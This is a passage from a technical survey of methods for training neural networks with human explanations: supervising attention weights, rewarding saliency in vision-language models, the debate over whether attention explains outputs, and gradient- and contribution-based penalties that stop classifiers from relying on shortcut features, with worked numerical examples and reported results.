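where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is close to 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. With this penalty, one network learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one.

More repetitions are not always better. By the last round on Decoy MNIST, some networks relied on the grey squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy fluctuated from round to round while training accuracy mostly stayed high. Validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so the expert has to compare what the networks rely on, and can start with the examples on which they disagree. For the horse photographs, the expert would look at a few sets of maps and pick the network whose maps highlight horses. This takes far less work than outlining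 every caption, but it helps only if one of the networks relies on the horses.

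## Supervising the attention weights inside a network

When a person has marked the words or regions that matter in each example, the training procedure compares those marks with a quantity computed from the network. Attention weights require the least extra computation, because the network already calculates them to produce its answer.

Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, calculate these weights from vectors at each position of the input: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Learned matrices produce all three from the position's current representation. The score for how well position $j$ fits position $i$ is

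$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The network turns these scores into weights as in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. Each layer does several such calculations in parallel with separate matrices, and researchers call each of them a head. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one sentence produces 144 complete tables of weights. Anyone who wants to supervise "the attention" of BERT has to pick a layer, some heads and a row of the table.

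The row of attention weights to supervise is easy to choose. BERT puts an extra token at the start of every text, and the classifier uses only that token's final vector. In the last layer, the token's attention weights set how much of each word's value vector goes into that final vector.

### From a marked phrase to a loss

A rationale consists of zeros and ones, while attention weights are fractions that sum to one. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, bridge this gap by dividing each mark $e_i$ by the number of marked words:

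$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

Take the sentence "The plot was truly awful", in which an annotator has marked the last two words. The target is 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose that the network's scores for the five words, before the exponential, are 1.39, 0.69, 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. According to Gao and colleagues, the usual losses for comparing weights with a target are squared error, cross-entropy and KL divergence:

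$$L_{\text{SE}} = \sum_i (a_i - d_i)^2, \qquad L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_i d_i \ln a_i, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i d_i \ln\frac{d_i}{a_i}$$

Here squared error is 0.56, cross-entropy is 2.30 and KL divergence is 1.61. Cross-entropy and KL divergence always differ by a constant that depends only on the target (0.69 in this case), so they have the same effect on training, but squared error behaves differently. If the network puts 0.98 of its weight on "awful" and 0.005 on each other word, squared error falls to 0.48 but KL divergence rises to 1.97, because KL heavily penalises any marked word that gets almost no weight. Many people would say this network had found the decisive word. The annotator never claimed that "truly" and "awful" matter equally, and the even split in the target comes only from the division.

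The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of word $i$ is $a_i - d_i$. For the original weights, that is 0.4 for "The" and −0.4 for each marked word. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the marked words' share from 0.20 to 0.33. In a real network the gradient continues into the query and key matrices, but it is still a first derivative. A loss on input gradients already contains a derivative, so training on it requires second derivatives, which take more time and memory. Attention weights also need no baseline input and no 50-step path, which slowed down Liu and Avci's method. They suit text particularly well, since annotators mark words and the network has a weight for each word or piece of a word.

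### Supervising only a few heads

Stacey and colleagues tested the squared-error version on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, a network can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, which is a well-known shortcut. The e-SNLI dataset adds human explanations for SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs. In one pair, a dog is swimming in the premise and sleeping in bed in the hypothesis, and the annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Stacey and colleagues marked the words of the pair that occur in the explanation ("dog", "sleeping" and "swims") and averaged the resulting target with one based on words that annotators highlighted directly.

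To choose the heads, they supervised each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer on its own and ranked them by the resulting accuracy. With $H$ supervised heads, the objective is

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{h,i} - d_i)^2$$

Supervising all 12 heads improved accuracy, but supervising only the best three improved it more. Different heads have different functions, so training them all to focus on the same words probably stops some from doing useful work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 25 training runs, for networks trained only on SNLI.

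| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Three supervised heads |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI, matched (other kinds of text) | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched (other kinds of text) | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS (pairs on which simple syntactic rules fail) | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool models) | 31.81 | 31.41 |

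The gains are small but mostly reliable, although the gain on HANS is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets, accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, so the benefit depends on which words people marked. A stronger model, DeBERTa, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI.

Some evidence suggests that the supervised network used the shortcut less. In the last layer of ordinary BERT, 23% of the extra token's attention went to the premise and the separator after it. With all 12 heads supervised, that share rose to 51%. The gain on SNLI was also about twice as large for the pairs where the hypothesis alone misleads.

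An earlier method by Pruthi and colleagues averages the weights over all heads and uses KL divergence. When adapted to this task, it did about as well on MultiNLI but produced only about half the gain on SNLI.

### Missing words cost more than extra words

All these losses treat the marked words as equally useful. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tests whether they are. It uses one network to select words and another to classify the text from the selection, rather than supervising internal attention weights, but its findings about human rationales matter for any loss that uses them.

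On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, BERT was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% of the time with only the rationales, the sentences that people had marked. This advantage disappeared once Carton and colleagues had removed about 40% of the marked words at random, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The rationales also varied in quality. BERT answered wrongly with 26% of them, and in about a quarter of those cases it would have been right with the full text.

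Training the selector to match the human marks word by word gave 67.0% accuracy, slightly worse than the 68.1% of BERT without rationales. The best variant reached 71.2%. It weighted errors on marked words five times as heavily as errors on other words, selected whole sentences, and tagged the selected words instead of hiding the rest. It found 78% of the marked words, up from 53%, while the share of selected words that people had marked rose only from 42% to 45%. Accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and from 89.7% to 90.1% on e-SNLI, where the gain was not statistically significant.

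These gains come from the best of up to 72 variants per dataset, so they are probably slightly inflated. However, extra weight on marked words also helped most in a regression over all the variants. Training only on the rationales that led to correct answers did not help, perhaps because it left the selector with less data.

Stacey and colleagues found that KL divergence was the worse loss for attention weights, even though it penalizes omissions most heavily and so should be better if omissions are the more harmful error. A likely reason is that a word with little weight in three heads can still affect the answer through all the others, whereas a word hidden by a selector is removed completely.

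### Human marks against cheaper guidance

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares levels of guidance on the same attention layer. The network is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

The least specific guidance penalized the entropy of the weights, scaled to be 1 when all words have equal weight and 0 when one word has all the weight. The five-word example has a scaled entropy of 0.91. A more specific method, called semi-supervision, used KL divergence to pull the weights toward nouns, verbs and adjectives. For classification, it also used how often annotators highlighted each word.

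For full supervision, comparing the softmax weights with the marks did not work in their experiments. They instead passed each word's raw score through a sigmoid function, which gives a separate value $b_i$ between 0 and 1, and trained the network to increase a soft version of intersection over union:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i b_i e_i}{\sum_i b_i + \sum_i e_i - \sum_i b_i e_i}$$

In the example, the raw scores become 0.80, 0.67, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50, so $J$ is $1/(3.13 + 2 - 1) = 0.24$. The values need not sum to one, so "truly" and "awful" can both approach 1.

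The comparison covered HateXplain (social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal), YelpHat (restaurant reviews) and e-SNLI. Human supervision improved agreement on all three and lowered classification performance only on e-SNLI. The entropy penalty also improved agreement, but only within a narrow range of strengths. When the penalty was too strong on e-SNLI, the weights for one pair of sentences about children lying on a rug collapsed onto "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis, and the overall F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. Semi-supervision did not hurt performance. It had little effect on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another, but on YelpHat it improved agreement more than human supervision did.

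Nguyen and colleagues blame the loss on e-SNLI on the annotation instructions, which led people to leave out, for example, words that occur in both sentences. The supervised selector of Carton and colleagues had the same problem in its basic form, dropping from 89.7% to 87.8%. Stacey and colleagues did gain from this dataset, but they combined the highlights with the written explanations and used the explanations alone whenever the highlights covered only the hypothesis. They also supervised three of 144 heads, whereas all the word vectors in the LSTM network have to pass through the one supervised layer, so a bad target does more damage there.

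Under every kind of guidance, the attention weights matched human marks less well with three or five LSTM layers below the attention layer than with one. In preliminary experiments with BERT-like models, Nguyen and colleagues saw little hope of finding a single layer or head whose weights looked plausible to people.

### Editing an attention map by hand

The Attention Branch Network has a comparable mechanism for images. A side branch takes the feature maps of a convolutional network and computes a value $m$ between 0 and 1 for each cell of their grid. The main branch multiplies the features in that cell by $1 + m$ before it classifies the image. The map of $m$ values resembles a Grad-CAM map, but the network uses it to compute the answer.

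Mitsuhara and colleagues let people correct this map. If the network misclassifies a horse as a cow and the map highlights the agency's caption, a person erases that highlight and adds one over the horse. Training then continues with an added penalty on the distance between the network's map and the edited one. Gao and colleagues point out that the method is limited to this architecture. Erasing the caption from the map also removes only its emphasis. The classifier can still use the caption, because features pass through at their normal strength where $m$ is 0.

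### Rewards for attending to the right region

Current vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers can guide such a model with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score, called a reward, for each response. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes responses with positive results more probable.

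Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, add a reward for saliency inside a box that people drew around the relevant region. They don't use the attention weights alone. For each generated word, the contribution of image patch $p$ is

$$c_p = \sum_{l,h} a_p^{l,h}\,\big(u \cdot W^{l,h} v_p^{l,h}\big)$$

where the sum runs over all layers $l$ and heads $h$, $W$ is the matrix that feeds a head's output back into the network, and $u$ is the output vector of the word in question. The term in brackets measures how far the patch's content pushes the model toward that word. A patch with a weight of 0.3 and a push of 0.1 contributes 0.03, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a push of 2 contributes 0.1. To score a whole response, Gong and colleagues replace $a_p$ with the product of two sets of weights, from the answer to the written reasoning and from the reasoning to the image. The map therefore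 leaves out anything that goes straight from the image to the answer. They add up the positive contributions over the words of the answer, and the reward is the resulting map's score in the energy pointing game, the share that falls inside the box.

The total reward is the saliency reward plus one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. Suppose four responses are all correct and well formatted, with saliency rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Standardising their total rewards gives −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. On easy questions like this, where every response earns both points, the saliency reward alone decides which response the training reinforces.

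Gong and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, on about 8,000 questions with boxes. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 84.0 to 88.2 on ChartQA, which tests reading charts, and from 49.1 to 63.7 on SalBench, which tests whether models notice what visibly stands out. Much of this improvement came from other parts of the training. The saliency reward added an average of 1.5 points over nine benchmarks, compared with the same reinforcement learning without it. The share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1% with the reward and to 25.3% without it. Gong and colleagues call a high share a sign of faithful reasoning, although it measures agreement with the people who drew the boxes.

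Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, object that a fixed box prescribes one route to the answer when others may work as well. In their method, a separate model finds the objects that the response itself mentions, and the reward checks whether the attention went there. If a sentence $s$ describes something in the image and the objects in it cover the patches $U_s$, its score is

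$$\phi(s) = \frac{\frac{1}{|U_s|}\sum_{p \in U_s} a_s(p)}{\max_p a_s(p)}$$

where $a_s(p)$ is the attention on patch $p$, averaged over the words of the sentence. The reward averages this score over all such sentences. It uses only two heads in layer 22 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which Berger and colleagues chose because this score went along with correct answers most closely in those heads.

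They also retrained the Saliency-R1 method on this newer model and tested every version on 25 benchmarks.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Released model | 61.1 |
| After fine-tuning on worked examples | 62.7 |
| Then reinforcement learning without an attention reward | 63.5 |
| … with the Saliency-R1 reward | 63.6 |
| … with a reward for a fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
| … with a reward for objects named in the question | 63.3 |
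| … with a reward for objects named in the response | 64.3 |

On this wider set of tests, the reward based on human boxes adds almost nothing. The self-grounded reward adds 0.8 points overall. It raises scores by 4.9 points on SalBench and 4.0 on MathVision, but lowers them by 3.0 on DailyClue, a set of everyday visual puzzles. The error bars reflect only the choice of test questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

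Training mostly changed what the model writes. Its responses shrank from 230 to 150 tokens on average and mentioned larger regions. When Berger and colleagues gave identical texts to the model from before and after training, the two rewarded heads put no more of their attention on the mentioned regions after training. Averaged over all heads in the layer, the share rose from 0.612 to 0.621. This is unsurprising because GRPO reinforces whole responses, and a response can score well by mentioning regions the heads already attend to.

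The formula for $\phi$ also gives the highest score to perfectly flat attention, which doesn't distinguish the object from anything else. Suppose an image has four patches with attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the text mentions an object in the middle two. The score is $0.1/0.7 = 0.14$, but it rises to 1 if the attention becomes flat. This matters in practice because attention in these models has sharp peaks in odd places, such as the top left patch in Qwen3-VL, which gets 6.6 times its proportional share. After training, the two heads had moved attention away from the corners, but mostly to other patches along the border, where people rarely draw boxes. Training with a version that divided by the mean instead of the maximum, so that flat attention no longer earned the highest score, scored 63.2, no better than training without an attention reward.

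### Whether attention weights explain the output

All these methods assume that a network relies on what it attends to. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks for text classification and question answering. They compared the attention weights with input gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and often found no correlation. They also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of each trained network fixed. They either shuffled the weights or searched for those that differed most from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged. Very different weights often gave equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

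This can happen because each word's vector also contains information about the rest of the text. In the film-review example, if every word's vector already encodes "awful", any set of weights gives the same average, even one that puts all the weight on "The".

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but dispute the replacement test. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any network that training could produce. The test is also too easy to pass, because a yes-or-no classifier reduces the 179 weights of a 179-word film review to a single number, and many combinations of weights will give the same result. In their view, the actual weights can still be *an* explanation even if other explanations are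 possible.

They proposed stricter tests. One is to train a network with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On two news datasets this hardly changed the F1 score (it fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). The network does not need learned attention weights there, so they explain little. On a task of diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test transfers the attention weights from the original network, an LSTM, to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter.

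In their last test, the most relevant to explanation supervision, they trained complete networks to make nearly the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had inserted by hand, and on three of the four tasks they were much less useful to the simple network. As in attention supervision, an added loss moves the weights, but it pushes them away from the original weights instead of toward human rationales. A network trained to match human rationales can also change its weights while its predictions stay almost the same. It can carry information from a shortcut word into the vectors of the marked words, attend to the marked words as required, and still base its answer on the shortcut.

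The results on MultiNLI and the hard SNLI pairs, where the shortcut helps less, are therefore stronger evidence than any improvement in agreement. The equal-weights test is also easy to run first. If a network does as well with equal weights, a loss on its attention can do little to change its performance.

It also helps to account for what each position contributes, as well as its weight. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) found many cases in which gradients predicted the effect of removing attention weights better than the size of the weights did. Gong and colleagues deleted the 30% of pixels that each explainer ranked highest and measured how probable the model's original caption remained, on a scale where the intact image scores 100 and a blank one 0. Deleting pixels by raw attention weights lowered the score to 73.5, while deleting them by the group's contribution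 map lowered it to 50.3. Using plain attention weights for the reward still improved the model over the version without a saliency reward, but by less than using the contribution map did.

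## Penalising sensitivity to regions marked irrelevant

Ross and colleagues penalise how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in the parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. This penalty is tied more closely to the network's answers than a loss on attention weights, which can change the weights without changing the answers. The method works with any differentiable network, with or without an attention layer.

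### The loss

Let $M_{nd}$ be 1 if feature $d$ of training example $n$ should not matter, and 0 otherwise. With $\hat y_{nk}$ as the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers. Since $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this term equals the negative log of the correct class's probability. The last term, weight decay, keeps the parameters small. The middle term adds up the log probabilities of all classes, takes the derivative with respect to each feature, keeps only the derivatives at features marked irrelevant, and squares them.

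The loss penalises large gradients in regions marked irrelevant but does not constrain gradients in relevant regions, because nobody knows how large those should be. If a network correctly classifies a digit as a 7 with high confidence, brightening one pixel of the stroke should not change its prediction. A loss that required large gradients on the stroke would make the network less confident.

Ross and colleagues use log probabilities because these worked best in practice, and the case of two classes suggests why. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z$ the score behind it, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

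$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\partial z/\partial x$ is 0.0099 in the first formula and −0.98 in the second. A penalty on plain probabilities would therefore almost disappear for examples the network classifies confidently, which are most examples late in training. The factor in the logarithmic version is zero only at $p = 0.5$, and training moves examples away from that point.

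### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is real evidence and $x_2$ a shortcut. In training both inputs equal 1 and the target is 1. With squared error, a weight decay of 0.1 and a penalty of strength $\Lambda$ on the shortcut, the loss is

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \Lambda w_2^2$$

The last term is the squared input gradient, because the derivative of the prediction with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

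$$w_1 = 10\,(1-w_1-w_2), \qquad w_2 = \frac{1-w_1-w_2}{0.1+\Lambda}$$

Without the penalty, both weights are 0.476. With $\Lambda = 0.9$, $w_1$ is 0.833 and the shortcut's weight, $w_2$, is 0.083. The prediction on the training data hardly changes (0.952 before, 0.917 after), but if the shortcut flips to −1 in use, the first model predicts 0 and the second 0.75. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ is $0.1/(0.1+\Lambda)$, so the shortcut's weight shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero, because weight decay penalises two small weights less than one large weight with the same sum.

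In this model the input gradient is a parameter, but in a deep network it is computed by a backward pass through all the layers. Training with the penalty then requires differentiating that gradient with respect to each parameter. This gives the mixed second derivative $\partial^2/\partial\theta\,\partial x$, which in effect takes a backward pass through the backward pass. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST for 50 epochs (passes through the data), ordinary training took 96 seconds and training with the penalty took 492.

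### Setting the strength of the penalty

Developers normally choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by its accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a penalty of zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. In their tests, accuracy on shortcut-free data also peaked there, and an error by a factor of ten did little harm. With a far stronger penalty, cross-entropy became negligible and the network guessed at random.

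The number itself doesn't carry over to other settings. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. Friedrich and colleagues used 10 for the same loss on Decoy MNIST with a different network, and values from 1 to 1,000,000 for variants with other explainers, whose scores are on different scales.

### Results on data with a known shortcut

Ross and colleagues used artificial images that can be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Penalising the network's sensitivity to the corners switched it from the corner rule to the top-row rule. The switch was gradual, and over a wide range of settings the network used a mixture of both rules.

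Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When they covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suspect that the top-row rule is harder to learn because, with four colours, three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

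Iris-Cancer, which joins 4 flower measurements to 30 unrelated tumour measurements, has only 100 examples. Across 350 random splits, an ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, and 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test set. Networks penalised for sensitivity to those measurements did almost equally well with and without them. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty also cancelled the effect of the grey squares.

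These are favourable conditions. The masks cover the shortcut exactly, and the remaining features are enough to solve the task.

### Penalising a late layer

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, the one that Grad-CAM uses. With $h_{nd}$ as a value in that layer and $c_k$ as a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes, their explanation loss is

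$$\sum_n\sum_d\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k c_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

This is faster, taking 291 seconds in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison. The formula penalises only the gradients, although Grad-CAM multiplies them by the layer's activations. Friedrich and colleagues' version penalises the finished map instead, so a cell with no activation adds no penalty, however large its gradient. In both versions, each cell summarises an area of the image larger than itself, so information from a marked region can reach neighbouring unmarked cells.

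Schramowski and colleagues tested their version on sugar beet leaves. They placed small leaf discs, some infected with a fungus, on a nutrient gel and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. A convolutional network told healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. This was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network recognised infected discs by the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots, and measurements confirmed that the gel reflected light differently in the two groups.

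A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason, so the masks marked everything outside the leaf. With the penalty, accuracy on the original test images fell to 95%. There were no test images without the shortcut, so Schramowski and colleagues painted over the background. When they filled it with the average colour of the whole training images, the penalty raised accuracy from 50% to 82%. When they used the average colour of the background, the penalty raised accuracy only from 81% to 87%. The ordinary network's accuracy depends so heavily on the fill colour that neither test measures its reliance on the gel precisely, but the penalised network did better on both. Its improved saliency maps are weaker evidence, because Schramowski and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at them.

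The same penalty failed on ordinary colour images of the same discs. At strengths from 0.1 to 1,000, the network never fully stopped using the background. The researchers' explanation is that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images lack. A penalty discourages the use of a shortcut, but the network stops using it only if the other evidence is good enough to replace it.

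### Penalising a region's contribution

An input gradient measures a slope. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise the amount that a region adds to the output. Their explainer, contextual decomposition, splits the network's class scores into two parts,

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

where $\beta$ comes from the marked group of features and $\gamma$ is everything else. It starts with the marked pixels in one part and the other pixels in the second, then carries both parts through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a + 3b$, with $a = 1$ from a coloured patch and $b = 2$ from the skin around it, the patch contributes 2 and the skin 6. Nonlinear steps need a convention for dividing their output, so the final score depends partly on that convention. The method, called CDEP, then penalises the absolute difference between $\beta$ and a target,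 which for a shortcut is zero.

The network's forward pass already yields these scores, so CDEP avoids the second derivative. On Decoy MNIST, however, Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP took 17.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for ordinary training. CDEP also used the most memory. It has an advantage when developers adapt a large pretrained network and keep its early layers fixed, because it then needs no gradients for those layers.

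Their main experiment used this setup to detect skin cancer. In a public collection of 21,654 images, about half of the benign ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and picking those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. They then trained the last layers of a pretrained network. The table gives averages over three runs.

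| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best on every measure, but leaving out the training images with patches achieved at least half of its gain in F1. The gradient penalty did worse than no penalty at all, but this result is hard to interpret. Computing the penalty's second derivatives in a large network took so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate and could not try many settings, so a well-tuned gradient penalty might do better.

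### Penalising influence on training

Input gradients treat the trained network as fixed. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, also consider how a feature affects training itself. They start from influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example were slightly different:

$$I(x, \theta) = H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

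The factor $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ measures how a small change in each feature would alter the example's effect on the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to all pairs of parameters, and a network with a million parameters has a trillion such pairs. Shao and colleagues replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which amounts to leaving it out, and sum the rest over the parameters. They multiply the result $I_{nd}$ by the input gradient $G_{nd}$ and penalise

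$$\sum_n\sum_d \big(M_{nd}\, I_{nd}\, G_{nd}\big)^2$$

This product is zero wherever the input gradient is zero. Shao and colleagues also allow mask values of −1, to favour a feature, but squaring removes the sign, so the published formula penalises a −1 as much as a 1.

Training on a quantity that already contains a second derivative requires third derivatives. Shao and colleagues report a modest increase in training time on Decoy MNIST, from seven minutes with the plain gradient penalty to nine, but the network stopped relying on the squares in fewer epochs. Friedrich and colleagues needed 1,009 seconds, about twice as long as for the gradient penalty, and had to cap the explanation loss to keep training from breaking down.

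Shao and colleagues also tested networks on photographs of horses and dogs. Many of the horse pictures have a source tag in the lower left corner, which makes them the real counterpart of the captioned horse photographs described earlier. A second test used images of beet leaves with the background marked as irrelevant. In the test images, they scrambled either the marked region or everything else. A network that ignores the marked region should do well when that region is scrambled and score about 50%, the level of guessing, when everything else is scrambled.

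| Training | Horses and dogs: tag scrambled | Horses and dogs: only tag intact | Leaves: background scrambled | Leaves: only background intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71% | 74% | 50% | 70% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 81% | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| Influence penalty | 84% | 76% | 62% | 51% |

On the leaves, the influence penalty worked as intended. For the horses, Shao and colleagues conclude that it corrected the network, because 84% is higher than 76%. However, the ordinary network scored only 74% from the tag region alone, so the penalised network had apparently learned to use the animal better without losing its ability to use the tag. The plain gradient penalty reduced that ability more.

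### Flat at the training examples, steep in between

A gradient describes the network's behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Take the function $f(x) = \tanh(10x)$, which climbs steeply from −1 to 1 around $x = 0$ and is almost flat elsewhere. Suppose $x$ is a marked feature with the value 1 in some training example. The gradient there is

$$f'(1) = 10\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(10)\big) \approx 8\times 10^{-8}$$

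Even with $\lambda_1 = 1{,}000$, the penalty is about $7\times 10^{-12}$, but moving $x$ to −1 changes the output by 2, its entire range. The penalty can therefore be negligible even when the network relies completely on the marked feature. Using log probabilities doesn't help, because they undo only the flattening in the network's last step, and this flat stretch can be anywhere inside the network. Integrated gradients would detect the reliance, since a path from −1 to 1 crosses the steep part and gives the feature a score of 2.

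The same thing could happen on Decoy MNIST. In training, every 6 has a square of shade 105 and every 7 has a square of shade 80. The penalty flattens the network's output at those two shades, but the output could still change abruptly between them. This evidently did not happen in the small network that Ross and colleagues trained, perhaps because digits are easy to recognise and such abrupt steps are hard to learn.

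In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced this failure with a small network and two input features, the second of which should not matter. After training with the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was vertical near every training point, as it should have been everywhere, but it curved between them. Strong weight decay straightened it. Heo and colleagues also proved that in Gaussian processes, statistical models whose smoothness can be set directly, changing the irrelevant feature still changes the output even if its gradient is exactly zero at every training point. The effect becomes small only when the model is very smooth. Weight decay makes a model smoother, but also less responsive to the relevant features. Heo and colleagues therefore prefer to alter the marked features during training, and they got their best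 results by combining this with the gradient penalty.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the penalty but apply it to the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\;\big\lVert M\odot\nabla_x f(x + M\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the input, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and the mask confines the change to the marked features. If the gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving the marked features a distance $r$ within it changes the output by at most $\delta r$. But the neighbourhood has to be wide enough. For $\tanh(10x)$ at $x = 1$, the largest gradient within a distance of 0.5 is only 0.002, but a neighbourhood that extends just beyond a distance of 1 includes the steep part around $x = 0$, where the gradient reaches 10.

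Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible for realistic networks. Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random points, searching with gradients, or calculating an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer test errors than with the best earlier methods.

### What the network uses instead

Suppose the two-weight model gets a third input, $x_3$, another shortcut that nobody has noticed. It also equals 1 in training. Without a penalty, all three weights are 0.323. Penalising $w_2$ with $\Lambda = 0.9$ reduces it to 0.045 but raises both other weights to 0.455, because nothing in the loss distinguishes the unnoticed shortcut from the real evidence. The two shortcuts' combined share of the prediction therefore falls only from two-thirds to just over half.

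The skin images contain such a third input. Doctors often put a ruler next to a lesion they think is cancerous, and in a rough count Rieger and colleagues found rulers in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Both the ordinary network and the one trained to ignore patches used the rulers. Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in a later version of the collection, then noticed that the saliency maps highlighted the dark corners of some images. They count exposing this unknown shortcut as a benefit of the method. A developer can mark the corners and train again, but the procedure doesn't show whether other shortcuts remain.

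### Shortcuts without a region of their own

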